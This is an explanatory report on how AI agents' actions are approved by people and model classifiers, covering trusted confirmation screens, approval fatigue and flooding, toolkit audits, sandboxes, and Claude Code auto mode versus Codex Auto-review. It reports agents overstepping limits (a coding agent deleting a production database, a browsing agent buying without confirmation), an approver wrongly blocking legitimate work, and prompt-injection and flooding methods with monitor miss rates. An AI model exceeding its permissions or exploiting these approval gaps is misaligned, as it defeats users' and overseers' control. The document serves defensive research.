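A simulated approver compared the whole screen with the one that the user's task should produce, and it never overlooked a difference. With this approver, 54% of attacks succeeded when the screen showed the agent's description of the call, and 3% succeeded when it showed the actual call. That 3% consisted of actions such as fetching a web page, which the policy allowed without asking for approval. The researchers treat the approver's performance as an upper bound on what a person could achieve.

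Another simulated approver believed the agent's words whenever they appeared. The trusted screen did not help this approver. Attacks still succeeded 54% of the time because the screen included the agent's explanation. Removing the explanation reduced the success rate to 5%. This is a reason to leave the agent's text off the screen, but the experiment did not measure whether the text helps people understand honest requests.

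*The Verifiable Action Card* reports a similar contrast in a working browser agent. Its software reads the recipient, amount and destination from the web form and shows them in the browser's own interface, which the page cannot alter. Attacks succeeded 78% of the time with no confirmation, 72% with a confirmation that took its wording from the page, and never with the card. The agent completed 78% of legitimate tasks with the card and 80% without any confirmation. But the simulated user who saw the card refused every action that the software marked as high-risk. This result shows that the software marked the test attacks correctly, but not whether a person would heed the warnings. The software also rechecks the recipient and amount when the form is submitted. ASU's digest covers more, since it would also detect a change to the text of a message.

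The largest test with real decision-makers used 15 language models from nine companies. They judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests, some of them slightly unusual. The models refused 30% of the attacks when they saw the agent's description and 98% when they saw the trusted screen. Every model improved, with individual refusal rates ranging from 13% to 52% with the description and from 90% to 100% with the screen. The agent's explanation did not harm these models' decisions when they also saw the trusted facts, and removing it changed at most two of a model's 34 decisions.

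On the trusted screen, the models did worst, at 88%, when the attacker substituted a plausible value, such as an account number with two digits swapped. The screen shows the altered number accurately, but the approver still has to notice that it differs from the one the user gave.

The trusted screen also led the models to refuse 16% of harmless requests, all of which they approved when they saw the agent's description. Most of these false refusals came from a flaw in the test. The researchers had used placeholder text instead of real message bodies, and only the trusted screen displayed the placeholders. The models gave the placeholder as their reason for 88 of the 103 false refusals, and without those the rate would be about 2%. The flaw cannot explain the improvement in catching attacks, because the models would still have caught 92% if every refusal of an attack that mentioned a placeholder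 counted as a miss. But a screen that shows more detail gives an approver more to object to, so real systems need to display message bodies in a form that users recognise.

None of these experiments used human subjects. The researchers assumed the simulated approvers' error rates, and a language model's decisions are not evidence of how people decide.

### Is a second device worth having?

ASU asks for approval on a phone, as many banks do. In the experiments, the phone brought no measurable gain over a trusted screen on the agent's own computer, which gave the same result in 137 of 140 combinations of scenario and approver and in all the AgentDojo replays.

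The three exceptions came from standing permissions, which only the phone version offered. With an approver who reads the screen but sometimes misses a changed recipient, these permissions cut the success rate of attempts to reach a new recipient from 20% to zero. With an approver who sometimes says yes without reading, they raised it from 30% to 70%, because one careless yes then covered later actions too.

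The experiments could not show the phone's main advantage because the attacker never controlled the computer's display. Malware with that control could change what the computer displays or press yes itself, but it would not be able to reach the phone. The phone's signature also lets someone else check the approval later, which could matter in a payment dispute. A second device therefore makes most sense when the agent's computer may be compromised or when the user may need proof of what they approved. It might also make people pay more attention, but nobody has tested that in this setting.

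### What common toolkits guarantee

Most developers use the approval function that comes with their toolkit rather than build a gateway like ASU, so the researchers audited ten toolkits and similar software for running agents. They ran nine with a stand-in for the language model and examined the released code of the tenth. One of the ten has no approval function, and two have more than one.

The researchers could measure effect binding in eight approval functions. Three ran only the action that the user had approved. OpenAI's Agents SDK, for example, does not resume a paused run if the arguments have changed. A fourth function, in Google's toolkit, could be made to run a different action only by someone who could write to its stored session. The other four allowed a change between approval and execution, although the researchers rate one of these gaps as minor. Two of these four, in LangGraph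 and Agno, run whatever arguments are in the saved state when the run resumes, so the action may differ from the one the user saw.

Five of the functions also did not fully enforce single use, because an approval worked a second time if someone restored an earlier copy of the run's state. From reading the code, the researchers concluded that no toolkit produces a signed record an outsider could verify. Toolkits also generally leave it to the developer to display the arguments clearly.

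These findings apply to the default functions, and a careful developer can close several of the gaps, for instance by letting only a trusted service resume a paused run. The audit does not cover Claude Code, Codex CLI or Cursor, which are among the most widely used coding agents.

### When the exact action is hard to read

An email call has named fields, so trusted code can display it in a form that most people understand. Coding agents often run shell commands, which are instructions to the operating system in a compact technical notation. The exact command may mean little to the user, and an attacker can disguise it. Weng addresses this case with a property called consent integrity, which has four conditions:

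- trusted software describes the action from the action itself;
- the description includes every fact that matters for security, such as what the command deletes or where it sends data;
- the agent can neither alter the screen nor answer the request;
- nothing except the approved action runs under the approval.

No software can work out what every possible command will do, so Weng relaxes the second condition. If the software cannot analyse a command, it must label it "uninspectable" instead of presenting it as safe. Weng's prototype analyses commands, writes the descriptions and ties each approval to one command. It assumes the other conditions are met, namely that the agent cannot bypass the software or tamper with the screen.

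Weng tested the prototype on 1,330 commands from a public catalogue of ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs. The prototype reported a specific danger in 405 of them and labelled 792 uninspectable. It passed the remaining 133 (10.0%) as harmless, and all of these used a program on its list of trusted programs. On 28,798 examples of normal use from another public collection, it labelled 87.0% uninspectable, mostly because the program was not on that list.

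The label therefore appeared on about 60% of the abusive commands and 87% of the normal ones. The two collections are not matched samples, but a user could hardly take the label as a sign of danger. A longer list of trusted tools would reduce these warnings but let more misuse through. Weng argues that software that only examines commands from outside cannot avoid this trade-off. Even a perfect description would guarantee only that the display is accurate, and Weng leaves the question of whether people understand it to future studies.

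### Approving evidence and results, not only the call

Sometimes a yes depends on much more than the call. Before a coding agent's changes become part of a project, a reviewer may read the changes, the test results and the project's rules. The call to merge the changes shows none of this. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, propose storing the evidence together with the decision. A separate component then checks four conditions before it merges anything:

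- the run passed through the approval that this action requires;
- the rules are the same version that applied when the reviewer decided;
- the changes are exactly those in the approval record;
- if the system is reusing an earlier decision, the evidence matches and the reviewer still has the authority to approve.

Only this component may hold the credential for merging. In the past, the person who approved a merge usually also held the credential and carried out the merge. If the agent holds the credential, it can merge without waiting for an answer to its approval request.

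Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the idea on records of past decisions, not in a live system. In one test, an automatic rule let short translations skip human review if they seemed low-risk. The original reviewer had decided differently from the rule in roughly 63% of the additional reviews it skipped. The stored records made these disagreements traceable to the rule but would not have prevented them. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore claim only that a valid decision covered the action, not that the decision was correct.

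An approved call can also have consequences that nobody approved. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which someone approves marking an invoice as paid. The call runs exactly as approved, but an automatic rule in the database also creates a notification. The paper's system, EffectMatch, holds back the database's changes, compares them with a list of changes the approver accepts, and undoes all of them if they differ from the list. It also cancels an outdated approval, for example if the company has since blocked the vendor. In tests on 206 business tasks, EffectMatch prevented every incorrect change and let every correct run finish. It cannot take back a payment that has already reached another company, so it can only stop the steps that would follow.

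### A truthful request for a harmful action

None of these designs stops a user from approving a harmful action that the screen describes accurately. Suppose an email falsely claims that the department head has approved a travel refund. The trusted screen shows the true amount and payee, but the false claim is about the reason for the payment, which the tool call does not contain. A user who believes the email will approve the refund, and the gateway will pay it. Approval flooding can also succeed with an accurate screen, if the user eventually says yes.

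European payments show how much harm can remain despite this kind of protection. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) and the European Central Bank reported that strong authentication has reduced fraud, most clearly for cards. But fraudsters increasingly manipulate people into authenticating fraudulent payments. Losses from fraudulent credit transfers reached 2.2 billion euros in 2024. Users bore about 85% of those losses, mainly because of scams that tricked them into making the payment. A code tied to the amount and the payee cannot stop such a scam, because the victim has agreed to both.

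## How often do people stop a harmful action when asked?

In the largest recent experiment, people refused a clearly dangerous command about one time in seven. Other studies found higher refusal rates, but harmful requests were far more common in those studies than in ordinary use. A low refusal rate is especially serious because an attacker whose first request fails can often have the agent make another.

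### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

The experiment appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced that a model approver would take over most of the permission prompts in the company's coding agent. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and answered permission prompts. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Nothing dangerous ran, regardless of their answers.

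Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command (13.6%, with a sampling error of about two percentage points). The model approver blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed six that testers had refused. Both the testers and the model approver caught 137 commands, and both missed 110. If a tester had reviewed every command that the model approver allowed, the number caught would have risen only from 937 to 943.

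Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The model approver's refusal rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would explain this pattern, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had already listed fatigue as a drawback of asking before every command. But tiredness within the session cannot be the main reason for the failures, because about 83% of testers who met the command early still approved it. They may have brought the habit of clicking yes from earlier work, not understood the command, or not cared what happened to a test machine.

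The decline is also less certain than it looks. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people, and Anthropic does not say whether it chose that command's position at random. If people who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 prompts, part of the decline reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue.

### Would people take more care with their own files?

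Anthropic designed the comparison and sells the product whose new default this experiment supports. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed 115 more. Several interviewees said they pay less attention to requests when the agent works in a controlled environment, and 82.2% of the survey respondents who answered the permission questions said they are more likely to grant permission there. Approving a destructive command on a disposable machine is partly reasonable.

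Two other features of the design would have made people catch the command more often than in normal use. People who know they are being evaluated tend to be more careful, and the planted command was clearly dangerous, whereas an attacker would prefer one that looks ordinary. It is hard to say which effects are larger. The comparison with the model approver is also incomplete because Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands either side refused in the experiment, and an approver that blocked everything would have caught 100% of the dangerous ones.

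Anthropic also studied real sessions, where users had something at stake. It used a model to grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of those with the model approver. This is some evidence that manual review is also weak outside the laboratory. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they do not show how often such harm occurs in general.

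Willison (2026), who has no stake in the product, accepts the main conclusion that constant approval requests do not lead to safe behaviour. He notes that the model approver still missed 11% of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's broader claims about prompt injection.

People have done better in other studies. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people without a software background to supervise a simulated day of agent actions. Those who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of the actions that went beyond the user's request. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved 55.0% of harmful requests when they saw only a short description. In these two studies, 7 of 18 and 6 of 12 requests were harmful, respectively, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious. The single planted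 command in Anthropic's experiment is closer to real use. However, the three studies also differ in many other ways, such as the participants' background and the wording of the prompts, so we can't attribute the whole difference in results to how rare the harmful requests were.

### Why do people reject plans more often than permissions?

Claude Code users reject 3% of single permission requests and 39% of plans for a whole task. Many users may approve permission requests by reflex and give plans more thought, as Anthropic suggests, but the gap could have several other causes.

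The simplest explanation for the low rejection rate is that most individual requests are harmless. If two requests in a hundred deserve a refusal, a user who catches both and refuses nothing else has a rejection rate of 2%. We therefore can't tell from a rate of 3% whether users have excellent judgement or none. Planted commands are much better evidence because the right answer is known. They suggest that people can discriminate a little, since testers refused the dangerous command more than four times as often as ordinary users refuse an ordinary request. After 50 prompts, however, the testers' refusal rate fell to about 5%, hardly higher than the 3% for requests in general.

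Users may also reject a safe plan because they prefer another way of doing the job, and the agent then writes a new one. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let users specify whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach. The 39% presumably includes many rejections of the whole approach, so it does not mean that users would catch 39% of dangerous plans. Anthropic reports no test in which it planted a dangerous step in a plan.

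Another possibility is that users can understand plans but not commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 of these, the approval prompt was uninformative. Such a prompt might show a short, routine command to run a setup script when the danger is inside the script, and even a fully alert user would approve it. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, and some reports involved both problems. The two problems can reinforce each other, because users have little reason to keep reading prompts they cannot interpret.

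The 97% figure also leaves out people who have turned off permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips these prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. Those who still see prompts are probably more careful than average.

These explanations could all be true, and we cannot tell from the published figures how much each one contributes. An experiment could separate their effects by showing some people a dangerous step within a plan and others the same step as a single request, and by varying how many prompts came before it.

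Self-reports do not settle the question either. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of the 107 people who answered the permission questions said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 76.6% said they take more care when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Only 13.6% of comparable people refused a clearly dangerous command, fewer than would be expected if these accounts were accurate. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) offers a possible reason from a preliminary study of 12 people, in which users could describe having paid less attention to an agent's work but did not necessarily notice the lapse as it happened.

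Earlier research on browser warnings and security dialogues found that people pay less attention to a warning after seeing it many times.

### Do people notice when an agent deceives them?

A user might miss a dangerous command but still sense that something is wrong with the agent. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are You Sure?* with 303 participants and nine simulated tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, answering email or planning a trip. In every task, an attack had compromised the agent. For example, a hidden note in a CV changed the ranking of candidates, and a manipulated booking tool inflated a competitor's price. Each participant did three of the tasks and could check the agent's work against realistic documents and inboxes. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

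Even by this generous measure, only 8.6% noticed anything when the sole warning was a disclaimer at the start, and 2.7% correctly described the attack. A reminder beside every answer raised the share who noticed to 20.0%. A dialog that interrupted the user when the output looked suspicious and required an acknowledgement raised the share to 25.0%.

The comparison between warnings is shaky. The paper gives the group sizes as 101, 103 and 99 in one place and as 183, 60 and 60 in another. It also reports that 85 of the 303 participants (28%) perceived an attack, which is impossible if the rate was at most 25% in every group. The group percentages may be shares of tasks rather than people. Either way, most attacks went unnoticed.

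The interrupting dialog helped most where checking was easy. The share of participants who noticed the attack rose from 6.3% to 40% for a cover letter and from 9.8% to 50% for a web search, but only from 7.9% to 15% for travel plans and from 9.3% to 15% for email. The dialog gives users a reason to check, but a complicated itinerary is still hard to verify. Some participants who missed the attack trusted the agent more afterwards because they took the warnings as a sign that the system was well protected.

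Participants' confidence in their ability to spot problems was not measurably related to whether they spotted them. With the disclaimer alone, technical professionals noticed problems slightly less often than others (6.8% against 9.6%). A gap of that size could easily be chance, though Li and colleagues call it an expert's paradox. The result still suggests that technical knowledge gives little protection.

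The study measured whether users noticed the attacks, not whether they refused harmful actions. Most of the attacks changed the agent's advice, so users had no approval request to reject. With a confirmation step, users at least know they have a decision to make. But users who don't suspect the agent have little reason to examine its requests closely.

### What happens when the agent asks again?

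Approval flooding exploits systems that give a yes after several refusals the same weight as a yes to the first request. Login systems that send a notification to the user's phone have the same problem, since an attacker who can trigger notifications at will may eventually get one approved.

Suppose a person refuses each harmful request with probability *h*, independently of the others. The chance of refusing all *n* requests is *h*ⁿ, so the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − *h*ⁿ. With *h* = 0.9 and 25 requests, this is 1 − 0.9²⁵, the 93% mentioned earlier. At the 13.6% refusal rate of Anthropic's testers, just two requests give the attacker a chance of about 98% (1 − 0.136²).

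| Chance of refusing each request | 1 request | 2 requests | 3 requests | 25 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (hypothetical) | 1.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 22.2% |
| 90% (hypothetical) | 10.0% | 19.0% | 27.1% | 92.8% |
| 59.7% (participants in Yan's study who decided on every action) | 40.3% | 64.4% | 78.7% | over 99.9% |
| 13.6% (Anthropic's testers) | 86.4% | 98.2% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

Under the formula, keeping the attacker's chance of success below 1% over 25 requests would require a reviewer to miss no more than about one harmful request in 2,500.

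Real decisions are not independent, however. Fatigue lowers *h* as the requests continue, so flooding is more effective than the formula implies. If *h* starts at 0.9 and falls by 7% of its value with each request, the chance that at least one of five gets through is 71%, compared with 41% if *h* stays at 0.9. Harmless requests can also cause fatigue, so an attacker may benefit from it without having caused it.

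Differences between people, by contrast, make repeated requests less likely to succeed. Suppose that nine people in ten recognise a certain harmful request every time and the tenth never does. The average refusal rate is still 90%, but 25 identical requests would succeed against only 10% of people, not the 93% expected if every decision were independent. Someone who has just refused a strange request may also become suspicious and stop the agent. Anthropic's experiment does not establish how consistently the same person refuses, because each tester faced only one dangerous command. When the refusal rate is as low as 13.6%, this consistency matters little, because two requests would succeed 86% of the time if the same people always refused and 98% if every decision were independent.

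### Can software limit the number of chances?

Many toolkits for building agents don't limit how many approval requests an agent can make in a run. The audit in *Approve What, Exactly?* could measure this in seven toolkits, and none had a limit. In five of them, a single turn by the model produced 20 pending requests at once.

The researchers' gateway allows one pending request per session, merges identical requests, accepts at most six calls a minute, and locks the agent out after three refusals. They tested it with a simulated reviewer that overlooks each kind of discrepancy with an assumed probability. Flooding succeeded every time without these limits and between 45% and 60% of the time with them. The limits gave the agent fewer chances, but the reviewer could still miss a discrepancy in each one. The lockout would help much less with people like Anthropic's testers, since three requests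 would almost certainly be enough to get one approved.

Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a stricter remedy, an approval budget. After a fixed number of requests in one task, the software refuses all further ones automatically. Their simulated reviewer refuses a harmful request with this assumed probability:

*h* = 0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3*L*) × 0.93ᵏ

Here *L* is the average number of harmless requests per task, and *k* is the number of earlier attempts by the attacker plus the number of earlier requests in the current task. The second factor represents workload, and the third represents the effect of repetition.

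This simulation tested the reviewer against a fully compromised model, with no policy enforcement. Severe actions went through in every run with no limit on requests, in 97.8% of runs with a budget of eight requests, in 73.2% with four, in 37.4% with two, and in 17.3% with one. With a budget of two, the agent completed 99.4% of harmless tasks, down from 99.5%. A budget of one reduced that to 95.4% because some tasks need more than one approval.

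These figures probably overestimate how well people refuse harmful requests. With no harmless requests to answer, the simulated reviewer starts by refusing 90% of harmful requests and would need about 26 repetitions to fall to the 13.6% that Anthropic measured. If a real user refuses only 13.6%, even a budget of one gives the attacker an 86% chance of success. A budget caps the number of attempts but cannot improve the first answer. When Aljumaily and colleagues put a strict policy in front of the same reviewer, no severe actions went through with any budget or without one, because the policy had already blocked them.

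### Does it help to ask less often?

If fatigue is part of the problem, fewer requests should make each answer more reliable, but an attacker can then use the actions that no longer trigger a request. *Approve What, Exactly?* explored this trade-off with another simulated reviewer, which was assumed to become more likely to approve with each request in a ten-task session. Attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the software asked about everything, 62% when it asked about nothing, and 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees. Actions allowed without asking accounted for 25 of those 31 percentage points, and the reviewer's approvals for only about six. The ranking of the policies changed with the assumed strength of fatigue.

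When an agent asks for confirmation matters to users, as well as how often. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 people worked with an agent on multi-step tasks. Confirming at chosen intermediate points reduced completion time by 13.54% compared with confirming only at the end, and 81% preferred it. This supports using a few well-placed checks to catch an agent's ordinary mistakes, but these results are about speed and preference, not resistance to attack.

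An organisation that relies on human approval can measure its own reviewers instead of assuming a value for *h*. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, suggest occasionally inserting a proposed action that is wrong but harmless, intercepting it before it runs, and recording how often reviewers catch it. They also suggest checking how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. If the records show that reviewers consistently approve by reflex, the organisation should classify the agent as one that handles whole tasks by itself and turns to a person only for help, whatever its approval settings require.

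## What do deployed agents do instead of asking every time?

Most deployed agents ask only about actions outside preset limits, and a growing number send even those requests to a second model instead of the user. Both methods spare users approval fatigue, but they also determine which of an attacker's actions can run without the user's knowledge.

Wang and colleagues catalogued the safeguards of 21 production systems, using public documents available up to April 2026. Sixteen let someone limit the tools, files or networks an agent can reach, 15 have a confirmation step, and 14 have written policies. None lets users label data to mark which sources they trust, although eight of the 59 academic papers in the survey propose ways to do it. Some of these proposals need little work from the user, and no company has adopted those either, so effort alone doesn't seem to explain the gap. Wang and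 colleagues suspect that people find it natural to ask whether an action is risky, but not whether a piece of data is trustworthy.

Five of the 14 written policies rely on the model to follow instructions in a text file, so they protect the user only as long as planted text doesn't persuade the model to do something else. Rules enforced by ordinary software don't have this weakness. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code explains that instructions in a prompt affect what the model tries to do but not what the program allows. But it is hard to get people to write good rules. In Yan's study of 113 people, which Salerno and colleagues summarise, policies that users wrote themselves blocked fewer overreaching actions than either human approval of each action or review by a model.

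### Sandboxes and standing permissions

A sandbox is a closed-off environment where an agent can work without asking, because the operating system or a virtual machine stops it from reaching anything outside. By default, OpenAI's coding agent Codex can read files, edit those in one project folder and run local commands, but it can't access the network. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and the other 720 would have needed the user's approval.

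A sandbox restricts an agent's actions whatever the reason for them, so it doesn't depend on detecting prompt injections. But it doesn't protect anything inside its boundary. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a sandbox that gave the agent write access to production systems during a development task. Sandboxes also suit coding agents, which can do much of their work in one folder, better than email assistants, which must send messages to the outside world to be useful.

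Users can also give standing permission, usually by clicking "always allow" or writing a rule, so that the agent asks less often. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule by June 2026 that lets some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic also reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow interpreters such as Python. The second kind of rule is nearly as broad as the first, because a Python program can do almost anything the user can. The 5% and 43% could be shares of all active users, which would mean that almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one with practically no limits, or shares of the rule-writers, which would mean that about a quarter of all active users did. OpenAI found that a "sizable minority" of its internal users allowed every command that begins with "python".

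Such a rule doesn't record why the user agreed to it, so it also permits uses they didn't have in mind. Suppose someone allows Python so that the agent can test their code. A week later, the agent reads a web page with planted text that leads it to run a Python program that damages the user's files. The rule covers this program too, so the software doesn't ask the user first.

A standing permission adds more risk for users who would have refused more of the harmful requests. If planted text misleads the agent with probability *p*, and the user refuses the resulting request with probability *h*, the attack succeeds with probability *p*(1 − *h*). With a standing permission, the user isn't asked, so the attack succeeds with probability *p*. For a user who would have refused 90% of harmful requests, the permission makes success ten times as likely. For a user who would have refused only 13.6%,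 like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, it makes success about 16% more likely.

Standing permissions also tend to accumulate, which Wang and colleagues call scope creep. Products make it easy to add a permission, but few help users withdraw one or see how much they have allowed. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. Software that turns those approvals into a rule could therefore make permanent a permission that the user granted without paying attention.

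### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode uses a model approver, which Anthropic calls a classifier. It began as an optional preview that Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using in isolated environments. It is now the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to *Permission modes*. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would also become the default in most Claude apps on three of its paid plans, so model approvers are no longer only for programmers.

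An action goes through up to four steps, with some exceptions for especially sensitive files and commands.

1. The software applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, block it or require a confirmation. Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as those for Python, but keeps narrow ones.
2. If no rule applies, the agent may read files and edit those in its working folder without review.
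3. The classifier reviews most other actions and either allows or blocks them.
4. If it blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer way to do the task.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's file of standing instructions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because a misled agent could use them to justify a harmful action. It also doesn't receive tool results, such as web pages and file contents, because planted text usually enters there. Anthropic gives the example of a file that contains an instruction to send the project's secret settings to an outside address "for validation". The classifier doesn't receive this text, but it can detect that the agent is about to upload secrets and that the user didn't ask for this.

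In auto mode, the classifier can judge a call in light of earlier ones. If the agent writes a program and then runs it, the classifier is supposed to consider what the program does. But the classifier doesn't see tool outputs, so it lacks evidence about where data came from. With the auditor's file, it might see a command that copies rows into report.csv without being able to tell whether they are totals or raw invoices. Anthropic accepts a similar limitation when an agent tries to cancel a job whose number the user never mentioned, since the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the number or invented it.

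A separate detector scans tool outputs before the agent reads them. If something looks like an injection, the detector adds a warning but leaves the text in place, so the agent can still use the rest of the page. To cause harm, planted text must mislead the agent, despite any warning, into taking an action that the classifier allows.

When one agent delegates a task to another, the second agent receives the instruction as if it came from a user, even if the first agent made it up. The classifier therefore checks the task before the second agent starts, while it can still compare the task with the real user's request. It also reviews the second agent's work at the end, in case that agent read planted text along the way.

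Anthropic's classifier blocks some actions whatever the user says in the conversation. By default, these include sending private code or secrets to outsiders. A user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command personally. The classifier also blocks many other risky actions, such as changes to a live service, unless the user has asked for that exact action. For example, a request to "clean up the repo" doesn't count as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

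If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. This limits how often a misled agent can try again, which makes approval flooding harder. But the user may then approve the kind of action that the classifier has just refused. Users may pay more attention to these requests because they are rare, but Anthropic reports no test of this.

### How often does the classifier get it wrong?

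The classifier works in two stages to limit false alarms. A fast first check blocks when in doubt, and a slower one reconsiders whatever the first flagged. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, and the two together blocked 0.4%. Even at the lower rate, an agent making 100 harmless calls would have about a one in three chance of at least one false block if errors were independent (1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰). Anthropic therefore lets the agent try another route after a block instead of ending the task.

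The second stage also lets through more of the dangerous calls. The full system missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, compared with 6.6% for the first stage alone. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. These results come from the launch version, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6. The default is now Claude Sonnet 5, so current error rates may differ.

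Model approvers have wrongly blocked actions before. In 2025, the newsletter Understanding AI described an apparent check of this kind in OpenAI's ChatGPT agent. The check stopped the agent from opening a supermarket's login page on the grounds that the user had not asked for it, although the request was legitimate.

### How OpenAI's Auto-review differs

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the reviewer as a second Codex agent with a narrower job. The reviewer considers only actions that would otherwise have needed the user's approval, so Auto-review relies more on the sandbox than auto mode does.

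| | Auto mode in Claude Code | Auto-review in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Most actions other than reading files and editing the working folder | Requests to leave the sandbox, and other calls that require approval |
| What the reviewer sees | User's messages, most tool calls, project instructions | User's messages, agent's visible messages, relevant tool calls and tool outputs |
| What the reviewer does not see | Agent's explanations, tool outputs | Agent's hidden reasoning |
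| What happens after repeated refusals | Asks the user after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Stops the current turn after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

In OpenAI's sample of 10,000 actions, the reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests and refused seven. After those refusals, the agent found another way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three, so the user had to answer three requests instead of 720. Much of the convenience comes from the sandbox, because most of the other actions had never needed approval.

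A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve one retry of that exact action, but the reviewer checks it again and can still refuse. This permission is narrower than "always allow" because it doesn't cover similar actions later.

### What do consumer agents ask about?

Operator, OpenAI's first widely available web-browsing agent, had to get confirmation before certain actions. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* names financial transactions, sending emails and deleting calendar events. But the model had to recognise when to ask, and it sometimes failed to. The NZ Herald published a user's account of Operator buying eggs without the required confirmation. OpenAI called this a mistake and promised stricter safeguards. Its later ChatGPT agent also paused for confirmation when needed, but that product is no longer available, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*.

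OpenAI's Dots, agents launched in September 2026, keep working when the user is away. The user gives a dot standing permissions during setup, when OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) tell users to "define what it can do on its own". Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, quotes OpenAI as saying that a dot uses only read-only tools when it looks for ways to help in the background. It therefore can't send or delete anything at that stage. It can still read planted text unsupervised, though, and that text could influence what it proposes later.

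*Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet feature still need the user's approval. For email and calendar entries, users of OpenAI's workspace agents for teams choose when the agents need permission, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches workspace agents*. Operator's policy generally required confirmation before sending an email, but in workspace agents that protection depends on the settings.

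### How well do model approvers stop injections?

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products against prompt injection. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, kept them from Anthropic, and ran each one ten times per model. An attack counted as successful if it led to an irreversible action that could harm the user, such as leaking private data or financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts per model succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Of the 720 attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, 42 (5.83%) succeeded.

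This result shows little about auto mode, because the classifier had almost nothing to stop. Even with no approver, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. The test is better evidence for Auto-review, even though OpenAI's product had the worse result. With full access and no reviewer, 19.03% of the attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded. Auto-review's mode prevented about two-thirds of that harm.

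The test also used fixed attacks, developed against the older Claude Opus 4.7. Other experiments have found that attackers who adapt to their target do much better. Ten runs of one scenario resemble each other, so the 720 attempts provide less evidence than 720 different scenarios would. Even if 4% of such scenarios could defeat auto mode, a random sample of 72 would contain none of them about one time in 20. Trajectory Labs used its own browser tools, so the test did not cover either company's built-in browser protections. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

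OpenAI's reviewer did much better in the company's own tests, refusing 99.3% of synthetic injection cases that involved running outside code, leaking secrets or uploading data. The figure fell to 90.2% when OpenAI included destructive deletions and data tampering, although the company considers many of the additional misses too minor to block. The Trajectory Labs result may be worse partly because its attacks were harder. Another possible reason is that OpenAI tested how the reviewer handles requests it receives, whereas a complete attack can succeed through an action that never goes to review.

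A two-week exercise with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, provides more useful evidence about Anthropic's classifier itself. Anthropic does not say who paid for it. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, so the results did not depend on whether a Claude model would have fallen for them. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets of attacks, the share missed fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the classifier probably misses a different share of dangerous actions in ordinary use.

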